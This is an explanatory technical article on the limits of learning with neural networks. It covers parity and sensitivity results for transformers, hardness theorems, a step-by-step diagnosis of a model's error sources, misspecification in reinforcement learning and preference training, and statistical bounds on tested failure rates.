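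Gradient descent fails on this problem, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) explain why in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. Write the label y(x) as 1 for an even number of ones and −1 for an odd number, and let F(x) be the network's output. With squared loss, the slope for one parameter is

2 × average of F(x)g(x) − 2 × average of y(x)g(x)

where g(x) is how fast the output changes with that parameter. Only the average of y(x)g(x) depends on the target, so call it the signal.

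The parities are all uncorrelated with each other, since any two agree on half of the strings and disagree on the other half. A single function g can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once. If we square the signal for each of the 2^d parities on d bits and add up the results, the total is exactly the average of g(x)². For a parity chosen at random, this gives

average squared signal = (average of g(x)²)/2^d

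| | 10 bits | 50 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Possible parities | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Average squared signal, relative to g² | 0.00098 | 8.9 × 10^−16 |
| Typical signal, relative to g | 3% | 0.000003% |
| Examples needed before the signal matches the sampling noise | about 1,000 | about 10^15 |

Enough training can pick up the signal with 10 bits, but with 50 bits the signal is smaller than the rounding error of the usual 32-bit format, about 0.000006%. So training computes almost the same gradient and takes almost the same path whichever positions count. Starting from different random weights doesn't help, because the formula holds for any weights chosen without knowledge of the target. A larger network doesn't help either, because the formula applies to each of its parameters.

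The result is an average over all possible sets of positions, and the signal can be larger when there are fewer possible sets. If the engineer knows that only two of the 50 positions matter, 1,225 sets remain. The typical signal can then be as large as 3% of g, about the same as for an unknown parity on 10 bits.

### Sensitive functions

The formula treats all parities alike, but a transformer usually learns the parity of two input bits much more easily than the parity of all of them. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) relates this difference to average sensitivity, the average number of single-bit flips that change the answer. The parity of n bits has an average sensitivity of n.

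When a transformer averages over 100 bits, flipping one bit changes the average by 0.01. For parity, every such change has to reverse the answer, so the rest of the network must magnify tiny differences, and this also magnifies small errors in the weights. An error that shifts the average by 0.01 makes every parity answer wrong, but it affects majority only when the vote is nearly tied, which happens for about 8% of strings. With 1,000 bits, a shift of 0.001 is enough to make every parity answer wrong.

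Hahn and Rofin prove that when a task's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, the weights that solve it lie in sharp, isolated minima, where the loss is low but becomes high a short distance away. Gradient descent takes steps of limited precision, so it can easily miss such a minimum or fail to stay in it.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, extend this account by looking at how sensitivity varies between inputs. An input has sensitivity 0 if no single flip changes the answer. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity inputs, once the inputs are long enough. They call a function unlearnable if the number of inputs with sensitivity 0 is below

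N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

where N is the input length, D the length of the model's vectors and L the number of layers. Parity has no such inputs. Neither does the function that simply returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. The average sensitivity of this function is only 1, so the earlier account doesn't rule it out. For majority, nearly all of the 2^N inputs have sensitivity 0, and the theorem doesn't exclude it.

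"Unlearnable" has a narrower meaning here than in an engineering report, because the theorem concerns arbitrarily long inputs and requires the model to answer with a fixed margin of confidence. With D = 256 and L = 4, the exponent is about 26.9. N^26.9 is larger than the total number of strings until N reaches about 200, so the limit can't apply to inputs shorter than that.

The theorem also assumes that the model's normalisation step omits the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with the constant included, only functions that always give the same answer can be recognised at every length. This rules out even majority, which transformers learn easily at practical lengths. In their experiments, which are a better guide to practice, randomly initialised transformers mostly computed functions with low sensitivity, and this bias persisted after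 training.

### Testing seven theories on trained models

Altabaa and colleagues tested how well such theories predict what transformers learn. They took six theories of expressivity and the sensitivity account, and used each to classify tasks as easy or hard. Their 19 tasks included majority, parity, looking up a bit by its position, binary addition, bracket matching and finding paths in graphs. They ran three experiments:

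- **Same length:** they trained four-layer transformers from scratch on inputs of one size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of that size. The training sets had between 256 and 65,536 examples.
- **Longer inputs:** they trained models on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding.
- **Language models:** they gave five pretrained models a description of each task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off and sizes up to 128.

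A task counted as easy if at least one model reached 90% accuracy at the largest size. For most tasks, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scored zero. The table shows how many predictions were right. Its last row, added for comparison, gives the score for predicting that every task is hard.

| Theory | Basis of its predictions | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
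|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Hard attention with causal masking | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Hard attention in both directions | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | Constant-depth threshold circuits | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier tokens | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Rounds of messages between machines | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Amount of information that earlier tokens must pass to later ones | 12 | 8 | 8 |
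| Sensitivity | Average sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| None | Every task is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP did best among the theories that covered every task, but for language models, simply predicting that every task is hard did better than any of the seven theories. In the same-length experiment, 34 of the 40 predictions that a task was hard were right, compared with 47 of the 83 predictions that a task was easy. Several theories classify a task as easy only because they don't rule out a solution, so training may still fail to find one.

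Parity shows the gap most clearly. The models failed even on 8-bit strings, although there are only 256 of them and each appeared about 256 times in the largest training set. After training, accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%, depending on the random seed, where guessing would give 50%. A network of that size could store all 256 answers, so expressivity doesn't explain the failure, even though three of the expressivity theories correctly predicted it.

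The gradient formula doesn't fully explain it either, because with 8 bits the typical signal is still 6% of g. Altabaa and colleagues think the sensitivity account comes closest to the cause. However, every run in this experiment used the same learning rate and 2,048 training steps. The result is strong evidence that this training method fails to learn 8-bit parity, but it doesn't prove that every other method would fail.

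Small differences between tasks had large effects on what the models learned. They learned the parity of a few fixed positions, though at 64 bits and above at most one run in 25 succeeded at each size. When the input specified which two or three positions to use, they failed. They learned to find the previous occurrence of a symbol and report what followed it. But when they had to do this twice in a row, they succeeded only on inputs of 8 symbols, and when they had to do it three times in a row, they failed at every size.

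Success on longer inputs often depended on the positional encoding, and no encoding worked for every task. For brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, only one of the 27 combinations generalised to size 256, and with only one of its five seeds. Someone who had tried a single configuration would probably have concluded that transformers can't learn this task.

The pretrained models did worse than the small ones on some simple tasks. Without reasoning, they solved only two tasks at size 128: checking whether all bits (or any bits) are ones, and checking whether a list contains a given link. They failed at majority, which small transformers learned easily. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most tasks, including parity, at every size tested. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one of the lookup tasks. The bracket result may be due to the answer format, which required a list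 of every legal next token at every point in the string. For addition, between 3% and 25% of answers ran out of space, depending on the format, but excluding them would not have changed the grade.

All five models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so these results don't show the limits of current models. The difference that reasoning made within one model is more informative. It doesn't separate expressivity from training, though, because writing out intermediate steps increases what a transformer can compute, and developers also train models to use those steps well.

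### Hardness with and without assumptions

To apply a theorem that a class of functions is hard to learn, the checker needs to know which algorithms the theorem covers and what it assumes. Some results need no unproved assumption because they restrict how the learner uses its data. For example, a statistical-query learner can query only averages over the input distribution, not individual examples. It can query how often the label is 1 when the third bit is 1, and each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent with large batches and limited precision works much like this, since a gradient is a list of such averages.

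As before, if a query's values lie between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can change the answer by more than τ. With τ = 0.001, each query can rule out at most a million parities. There are about 10^15 parities on 50 bits, so finding the right one takes about a billion queries, and each added bit doubles that number.

Elimination avoids this limit because it uses individual examples. Gradient descent can sometimes avoid it too. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if the batches are very small and the precision is high enough. But the proof uses a network designed for that purpose, so it gives little reason to expect the same from an ordinary network.

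Results based on cryptography cover every efficient algorithm, including elimination, but they depend on a conjecture. Kearns and Valiant showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) that an efficient learner for constant-depth threshold circuits would break widely used ciphers. In a single pass, a transformer can compute no more than circuits of this kind can.

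Cryptographers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn parity from examples with some wrong labels when the number of bits is large. With 50 bits and a fault that flips 5% of labels, 50 examples have an 8% chance of all being correct, so elimination succeeds after a few attempts. With 500 bits, the chance that 500 examples are all correct is about 7 × 10^−12.

Other theorems show that finding the best fit to a training set is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can always do it unless P = NP. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) prove this for a single ReLU unit in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*. These theorems are about the worst possible training sets, but large networks often fit real ones almost perfectly.

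### Results that relied on the exponential time hypothesis

Some learning results depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

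OpenAI announced its refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* presented an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model had found the algorithm's core on 16 October without human input, and the result has a formal version in the proof checker Lean.

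Theorems that assumed ETH now lack support unless someone proves them another way. These include some of Goel and colleagues' lower limits on training time, which assumed a stronger form of ETH. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier, 2022) also relied on ETH for its result that known brute-force methods for fitting small ReLU networks are essentially the best possible. The NP-hardness result for a single unit still holds because it assumes only P ≠ NP. The gradient formula, the statistical-query limit and the sensitivity theorems did not use ETH.

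The refutation doesn't make any network easier to train in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input.

### Hard classes and individual targets

If a theorem shows that a class of functions is hard to learn, no efficient algorithm of the kind it covers can learn every function in the class. The theorem doesn't show that any particular function is hard. For example, an engineer who suspects that the target is the parity of all 50 bits can compute that parity with one line of code and add it to the inputs. The network then only has to copy that input, even though the class of all parities is as hard to learn as before.

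A target can also be hard for one training method even though it belongs to an easy class. There are only 256 parities on 8 bits, and a computer could check them all instantly, yet the transformers in the experiment failed. So a hardness theorem is a good reason to run a small training trial early in a project, but it can't replace the trial. The absence of such a theorem isn't evidence that training will work.

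### Teaching the intermediate steps

One remedy is to break the target into steps and supply a correct label for each. Suppose a parity depends on 16 hidden positions out of 50. The training data could include the parities of eight pairs of those bits, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight, and finally of all 16. Each of the first eight labels depends on one of 1,225 possible pairs, so the gradient can carry a usable signal. If the data gave only the final answer, training would have to find the right set of 16 positions among about 5 trillion.

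*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves that this kind of supervision can make an otherwise unlearnable parity problem learnable. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends the result to a one-layer transformer, which learns parity in a single gradient update when training supplies the correct earlier steps.

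In one experiment by Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers failed to learn to tell whether a list of links contained a given link when the only label was the final answer. After the researchers labelled each link in the list as a match or not, the models solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. One configuration trained on small graphs worked up to size 256. But the researchers had also moved the question in front of the list, so the model could compare each link with it while processing the list. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra labels.

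Someone has to produce the intermediate labels, which usually requires knowing a method for solving the task. If that method exists as ordinary code, the engineer may not need a learned component for that part. After training, the model also has to rely on its own earlier steps. Even with 99% accuracy per step, it would get every step of a 50-step solution right on only 61% of inputs.

### Changing the training examples

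A curriculum, which presents easier examples before harder ones, can help without any extra labels. Suppose 10 of 50 positions count towards a parity. On random strings, no single bit reveals anything about the label, which is odd half the time whether that bit is 0 or 1. Now suppose that training starts with strings in which each bit is 1 only 5% of the time:

| Bit examined | Label is odd when the bit is 1 | Label is odd when the bit is 0 |
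|---|---|---|
| One of the 10 that count | 69% | 31% |
| One of the other 40 | 33% | 33% |

In 2,000 such strings, a given bit is 1 about 100 times, which is enough to tell 69% from 33% reliably. A learner can therefore find the relevant positions one by one, then continue with ordinary strings. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, prove that mixing input distributions in this way can greatly reduce the computation a network needs to learn a parity. They also describe another class of functions for which such curricula don't help, so the method needs testing on the actual target.

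This remedy requires labels for unusual inputs. An engineer with a simulator can generate them, but one who has only recorded data may have too few. Training also has to end with inputs like those the model will receive in use, since good results on the easy examples are weak evidence of how it will do on the rest.

In other cases, the best change is to remove examples that the model is too small to solve. *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, October 2025) studies the task of deciding whether two nodes in a graph are connected. The researchers prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve the task when the shortest path between any two connected nodes has at most 3^L links, or nine links for two layers.

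When most of the training graphs were within this limit, the model learned a correct method that extends paths layer by layer. When too many were beyond it, the model learned a shortcut based on how many links each node has. Nodes with many links are more likely to be connected to each other, so the shortcut is often right, but it fails on graphs built differently. Restricting the training data to graphs within the limit led both the simplified model and standard transformers to learn the correct method.

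Adding more difficult graphs to the training data would have made the problem worse. But the restricted model still can't solve graphs beyond its limit, so an engineer who expects it to encounter such graphs needs more layers as well as different training data.

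## Finding out which assumption has failed

When a finished model makes too many mistakes, an engineer can't tell from its test error alone which of the four sources of error is mainly responsible. The engineer can narrow this down with a series of quick experiments that each change or remove one source.

Suppose a network sorts photographs of machine parts into sound and defective, with equal numbers of each. It was trained on 20,000 photographs, and repeated labelling suggests an irreducible error, or floor, of 4%. The table shows the whole investigation, with illustrative figures throughout.

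| Test | Result | Main suspect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the errors | Floor 4%, training error 15%, test error 16% | Approximation error, optimisation error or a bug |
| Fit 32 photographs | Training error 0% | Approximation or optimisation error |
| Fit random labels | Training error 41% (guessing gives 50%) | Approximation or optimisation error |
| Use four times as many parameters | Training error 14%, test error 15% | Optimisation error |
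| Use twice as much data with the original network | Training error 15.3%, test error 15.8% | Optimisation error |
| Copy a network of the same architecture | Disagreement on 12% of training photographs | Optimisation error |
| Retrain the original network with better settings | Training error 5%, test error 9% | Estimation error |

### Comparing training error, test error and the floor

Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, splits a model's error by subtraction. In one example, a speech recogniser gets 15% of its training recordings and 30% of held-out recordings wrong, while the best possible system would get 14% wrong. Ng calls the 1-point gap between the best possible error and the training error avoidable bias, and the 15-point gap between the training and held-out errors variance. The recogniser fits its training data almost as well as possible but does much worse on new recordings.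 The parts network has the opposite problem, with 11 points of avoidable bias and 1 point of variance.

Avoidable bias combines approximation and optimisation error. If the model class contained a network with an error near 4%, that network would also get only about 4% of the 20,000 training photographs wrong. So either the class contains no such network, or training failed to find it.

The comparison depends on an accurate estimate of the floor. If the true floor were 14%, the parts network would already be nearly as good as possible. Many training methods also randomly alter the photographs or switch off parts of the network, and a training error measured under those conditions can be too high. With 1,000 test photographs, a test error of 16% has a standard error of 1.2 points, which is more than the gap between training and test error.

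### Fitting one small batch

*Practical Tips when Training Neural Networks* (Hanna, 2023) recommends training on a single batch of examples, or even a single example, until the loss is close to zero. Almost any working network can memorise a batch of 32 photographs, so if the loss stays high, the cause is usually a bug, such as a loss with the wrong sign or a layer that receives no gradient. A badly chosen learning rate (the size of each training step) can also be the cause.

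Passing this test proves much less. Memorising 32 labels takes far less capacity than learning the task. A network can also memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones, so it will still pass if a bug pairs each photograph with another photograph's label.

### Fitting random labels

A harder version replaces every label in the training set with a random one. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* with CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. A small version of the image network Inception fitted 100% of the random training labels, using the same settings as for the real labels. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a larger version of Inception fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

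Zhang and colleagues also prove that a small network can fit any choice of labels. For n different inputs of d numbers each, a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights is enough. The construction uses d weights to place the inputs along a line, n biases to position the bends in the network's output, and n output weights to set the output at each input in turn. For 20,000 greyscale photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, that is 44,096 weights.

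A network that can fit random labels could have fitted the real ones too, so neither the model class nor the training method prevents a low error *on the training set*. This doesn't show that the class contains a function that is right about new photographs, and if a network can memorise anything, zero training error is no evidence that it has learned the task.

A network's success in fitting random labels isn't a reason to reject it. The Inception network in the CIFAR-10 experiment reached a test accuracy of up to 89% when trained on the real labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from these experiments that a learning algorithm can generalise well without having a simple model class.

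The parts network fails this test, with a training error of 41%. It may be too small to store 20,000 random labels, or training may not find the weights that store them. Zhang and colleagues saw the second problem with AlexNet, an older image network. It fitted 99.8% of the random CIFAR-10 labels, but training failed to converge when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. An engineer should therefore switch off such penalties before concluding that the network is too small.

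### Enlarging the model, then the data

If approximation error is the main problem, a larger model should have a clearly lower training error. In the parts example, quadrupling the number of parameters lowers training error by only 1 point, so the problem is more likely to be the training.

This evidence is weak whether or not the larger model does better. Larger networks are often easier to train, so performance may improve even if the smaller class already contained a good model. If performance doesn't improve, the class may still be too limited, because the engineer may have enlarged the wrong thing. For example, a monotone network can't represent an alarm that sounds only between two pressures, however many units it has.

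Adding data tests for estimation error. Ng recommends plotting a learning curve, and it helps to include the training error. As the data grow, the training error usually rises, because more examples are harder to fit, while the test error falls towards it. If the training error is already 15%, more data of the same kind will probably not bring the test error much below that. Doubling the data for the parts network narrows the gap between training and test error from 1 point to half a point and hardly changes the test error. But if the new photographs came from a different camera, the error floor might have changed too, and the engineer could no longer compare the two results.

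### Copying a known network

To separate approximation error from optimisation error, an engineer can train a network on a target that its architecture can certainly represent. The engineer uses the outputs of one network, the teacher, as labels, then trains a second network of the same architecture, the student, to reproduce them from random starting weights. The approximation error is zero because the teacher's own weights are a perfect solution. The irreducible error is also zero, so the engineer doesn't need to estimate it. If the student's outputs still differ from the teacher's on the training inputs, the cause is optimisation error.

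Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, ran this test with ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the training data, and on 83% after 5,000. A different training algorithm, Adam, did worse.

They then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With up to 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, training ended in a poor solution. With 37.5%, the student's agreement with the teacher rose to nearly 100%. So training can reach the teacher's solution from nearby but misses it from a random start. Giving the student the same *initial* weights as the teacher made no difference.

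The test can also show when the data don't determine the target, because the student then matches the teacher on the training inputs but not on new ones. Stanton and colleagues found that adding artificial images improved agreement on test images but reduced it on the training images, because the larger set was harder to fit.

The student must be at least as large as the teacher. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that small students can't imitate large teachers because their capacity is too low, so a mismatch there wouldn't show whether training had failed. A teacher with random weights usually computes a function that changes little when the input changes, which may be much easier to learn than the real target. A trained teacher is more realistic, but copying it exactly may be harder than the real task. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, some students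 failed to copy their teachers but classified test images more accurately than the teachers did.

In the parts example, the student disagrees with the teacher on 12% of the training photographs. The engineer tries other learning rates until the disagreement falls to 1%, then uses the same settings on the real labels. The training error drops to 5% and the test error to 9%. Because the architecture hasn't changed, this proves that the model class already contained a much better network. If the floor is 4%, the approximation error is at most about 5 points.

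The largest gap is now the 4 points between training and test error, so more data may help. The earlier test of whether more data helps no longer applies, because poor training had hidden the estimation error. An engineer should repeat the comparison after each fix.

### Why data can't confirm that the class contains the target

The engineer could tell whether a better predictor existed only because someone else had estimated the error floor. This limit is general. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) proves that no algorithm can reliably determine from ordinary samples whether a model class contains the best possible predictor.

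The proof compares two worlds. The model class contains a single function, which always outputs 1/2, and the loss is the squared difference.

- **Fair coin:** nature tosses a coin for every example and uses the result, 0 or 1, as the label. The best possible predictor outputs 1/2, so the class contains it. The irreducible error is 1/4 and the approximation error is 0.
- **Fixed random labelling:** nature tosses a coin once for every possible input, writes the results in a table and always uses the table. The best possible predictor is the table, which the class doesn't contain. The irreducible error is 0 and the approximation error is 1/4.

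As long as no input appears twice, the labels in both worlds are independent coin tosses, so the samples have exactly the same distribution. Only a repeated input can tell the two worlds apart, because its two labels differ half the time in the first world and never in the second.

With N equally likely inputs and n samples, the expected number of repeated pairs is

n(n − 1)/(2N)

With 10^12 possible inputs and 10,000 samples, the chance that any input repeats is about 0.00005. If the two worlds are equally likely beforehand, no method can identify the right one more than 50.003% of the time. The engineer would need about 1.4 million samples to expect one pair with the same input. A camera image has far more than 10^12 possible values.

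The tests described above don't solve this problem. A large network could memorise the sample in either case, and its predictions for new inputs would be no better than guessing.

Jiang's proof doesn't apply if the engineer can repeat an input, for example by resetting a simulator to the same state and drawing a new outcome. If the engineer can assume that the target changes slowly, similar inputs can be treated as repeats, as in the nearest-neighbour check. This doesn't make sense if the target is a random table. Data can also sometimes *refute* the claim that the class contains the best predictor. If a neural network has a clearly lower test error than the best linear model, the best possible predictor isn't linear.

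The error of a given model is much easier to measure. In both worlds, the function that always outputs 1/2 has an error of 1/4, which we can measure on a test set without any repeated inputs. The uncertainty in an average loss measured on n test examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however many possible inputs there are. For a yes-or-no task with 10,000 independent test examples, the true error is within 1.4 percentage points of the measured error with 95% confidence. An engineer can justify using a trained model by its measured error, but needs knowledge of the system to support the claim that the class contains the target.

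### Value functions that are almost right

In ordinary prediction, a slightly false assumption of this kind usually does little harm. If the best model in the class is off by a small amount, the trained model will be off by about that amount plus the other errors. In reinforcement learning, the harm can be much greater.

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a value function, which gives the total future reward an agent can expect from a situation or an action. Rewards further in the future count less, by a factor γ per step. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value. The guarantees for these methods often assume the model class contains the true value function.

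Which assumption has failed can depend on how the engineer describes the problem. In Jiang's example, two equally common situations give rewards of 1 and 0, and a preprocessing step makes them look identical to the model. With the same data and algorithm, a model that predicts 0.5 for both is exactly right if the preprocessing is considered part of the environment, but off by 0.5 if it is considered part of the agent.

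Suppose the estimated value of every situation is within ε of the truth. Such errors can make the agent choose an action that is up to 2γε worse than the best one, and it can repeat this at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the resulting bound, proved by Singh and Yee in 1994:

lost value ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the loss can be 198 times ε. This is a worst case, and it assumes the agent already has a value function with a small error everywhere.

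Finding such a function can be the harder part. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove that the number of attempts an agent needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when a linear model approximates the value of every course of action well. This holds even if the agent knows exactly what its actions do and only the rewards are unknown.

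Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, reduce the argument to a single choice. Suppose one of a million actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Their theorem shows that about 11,000 features per action can be enough for some linear model to predict every reward to within 0.1. But the agent gets only zeros until it tries the right action, which takes about 500,000 tries on average. If the linear model were exact, about 11,000 tries would be enough to work out its weights.

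Accepting a larger error makes the problem manageable. With 50 features and a linear model accurate to within 0.001, Lattimore and colleagues' method finds an action within about 0.022 of the best in fewer than 300 tries, however many actions there are. In general, the error grows by a factor on the order of √d, where d is the number of features. Ordinary prediction avoids this factor because only the average error matters, but an agent that looks for the highest value tends to pick actions that the model overestimates.

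Experiments suggest that the problem also occurs outside artificial examples. In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) applied fitted Q-iteration to recorded data from six standard control tasks. This method repeatedly trains a model on the observed rewards plus its own earlier predictions of future value. An error that grows by 10% in every round is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 rounds.

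Their features came from networks already trained on the same tasks, but the errors still grew substantially. For a simulated walking robot, they started with a million samples from the behaviour they wanted to evaluate. Adding samples from random behaviour made the estimates worse, although more varied data would normally seem helpful. They note that learning from recorded data has succeeded elsewhere, but under stronger conditions than ordinary prediction needs. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) proves that errors can multiply this way even when the linear model is exactly right for every course of action, so a good model class isn't always enough.

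### Methods for a class that doesn't contain the target

Since engineers can rarely show that the target lies in the class, researchers have looked for methods that work when it doesn't. Some of the damage comes from the usual way of choosing a model. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows how this happens when the inputs in use differ from those in training.

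Suppose model A is off by 0.05 everywhere, while model B is exactly right on 99% of the training inputs and off by 0.5 on the other 1%. Both have an average squared error of 0.0025, so a tiny change could make least-squares training select B. If all the inputs in use come from that 1%, B's squared error is 0.25, 100 times that of A, and more data wouldn't help.

Their remedy is to compare each pair of models only on inputs where the two predictions differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, only the 1% counts in this example, and A wins clearly. They prove that the resulting error doesn't grow with the difference between the training inputs and the inputs seen in use. In reinforcement learning, the method prevents the same kind of error growth under some conditions on the data, though earlier results show that no method can under weaker conditions.

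Language models face a related problem, because each token they generate depends on the earlier ones. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that if the model class contains the target, the guarantee for standard training doesn't get worse as the text gets longer. If the class doesn't contain the target, the ratio of the trained model's error to that of the best model in the class can grow at least in proportion to the length. A different method avoids this growth but takes too much computation. The paper also shows that, for a simple class of models, no efficient method can avoid the growth entirely if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

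Fine-tuning on human preferences can go wrong even with unlimited, clean data. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and chooses the answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1.

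If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, training raises θ because people prefer the first. Raising θ also makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely, and the average reward falls from 1 at θ = 0 to 0.88 at θ = 0.5. Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO with extra adjustable variables, which matched held-out human preferences better in their tests on language models.

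Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study a form of reinforcement learning common in language-model training, which penalises the model for moving away from a reference version. Their bound on the lost reward includes a term for how far the class is from the target. However, their main guarantees require the engineer to supply that distance, and by Jiang's argument, ordinary samples generally can't reveal it. For recorded data, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists an important unsolved case in which the class doesn't contain the target and the data leave out some situations. The two problems interact, because an imperfect class can change which situations the data need to cover.

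## Bounding the trained model's error statistically

A sample can bound the error of one trained model, even though it can rarely show that the model class contains the target. The simplest method uses a held-out test set.

Suppose the model's true error is p, and the n test examples are independent draws from the inputs it will meet in use. The number of mistakes then follows the binomial distribution:

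P(at most k mistakes) = sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. The probability falls as p rises, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which it equals 0.05. If the true error were any higher, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time.

With no mistakes, only one term remains:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

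3,000 trials without a mistake support an error rate of at most 0.1%. One mistake raises the limit to 0.16%, and ten mistakes raise it to 0.56%. The cruder rule that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n would give 2.2% for 3,000 clean trials, because it allows for as much random variation as a model that is wrong half the time would show.

The examples must be independent. Three thousand frames from one minute of video are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The error rate of the labels must also be lower than the model error rate the engineer wants to demonstrate. In the pressure example, where a fault flips 5% of the labels, even a perfect model would appear to make about 150 mistakes in 3,000 trials.

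### Failure rates too low to test

Some components must fail far less often than once in a thousand trials. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA write that life-critical systems typically need a failure probability between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for a mission of one to ten hours.

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Setting this chance to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ. To support a rate of one failure in 10^9 hours, the engineer needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten this to 34 years. If one copy fails and the engineer retrains the model, the count starts again because the retrained model is a new model.

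Butler and Finelli also consider methods that try to avoid restarting the count by extrapolating from the failures engineers have already found and fixed. For six experimental programs, they calculated that finding just the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

An engineer could also build three versions of the program and take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, the vote fails only about three times in 10^12 executions. At one execution per second, that is about 10^−8 per hour. Without independence, the rate could be as high as 10^−2 per hour. To show that simultaneous failures are rare enough, the engineer would have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together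 much more often than independence predicts. Networks trained on the same data probably share even more mistakes.

Faster testing can help when a system receives few inputs. If it receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time in one of Butler and Finelli's examples falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second. Faster testing also requires a quick way to tell whether each answer is right.

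*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the standard's most demanding safety level, but another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Reusing a test set

The binomial limit applies to a model that the engineer chose without looking at the test set. As Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) note in *Bound to Disagree*, the measured error becomes a biased estimate once the choice of model depends on the data.

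For example, suppose 1,000 models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions. There is an 83% chance that at least one gets 65 or more right. In that case, an engineer who picked the best model would report an error of 35% or less, although its true error is 50%.

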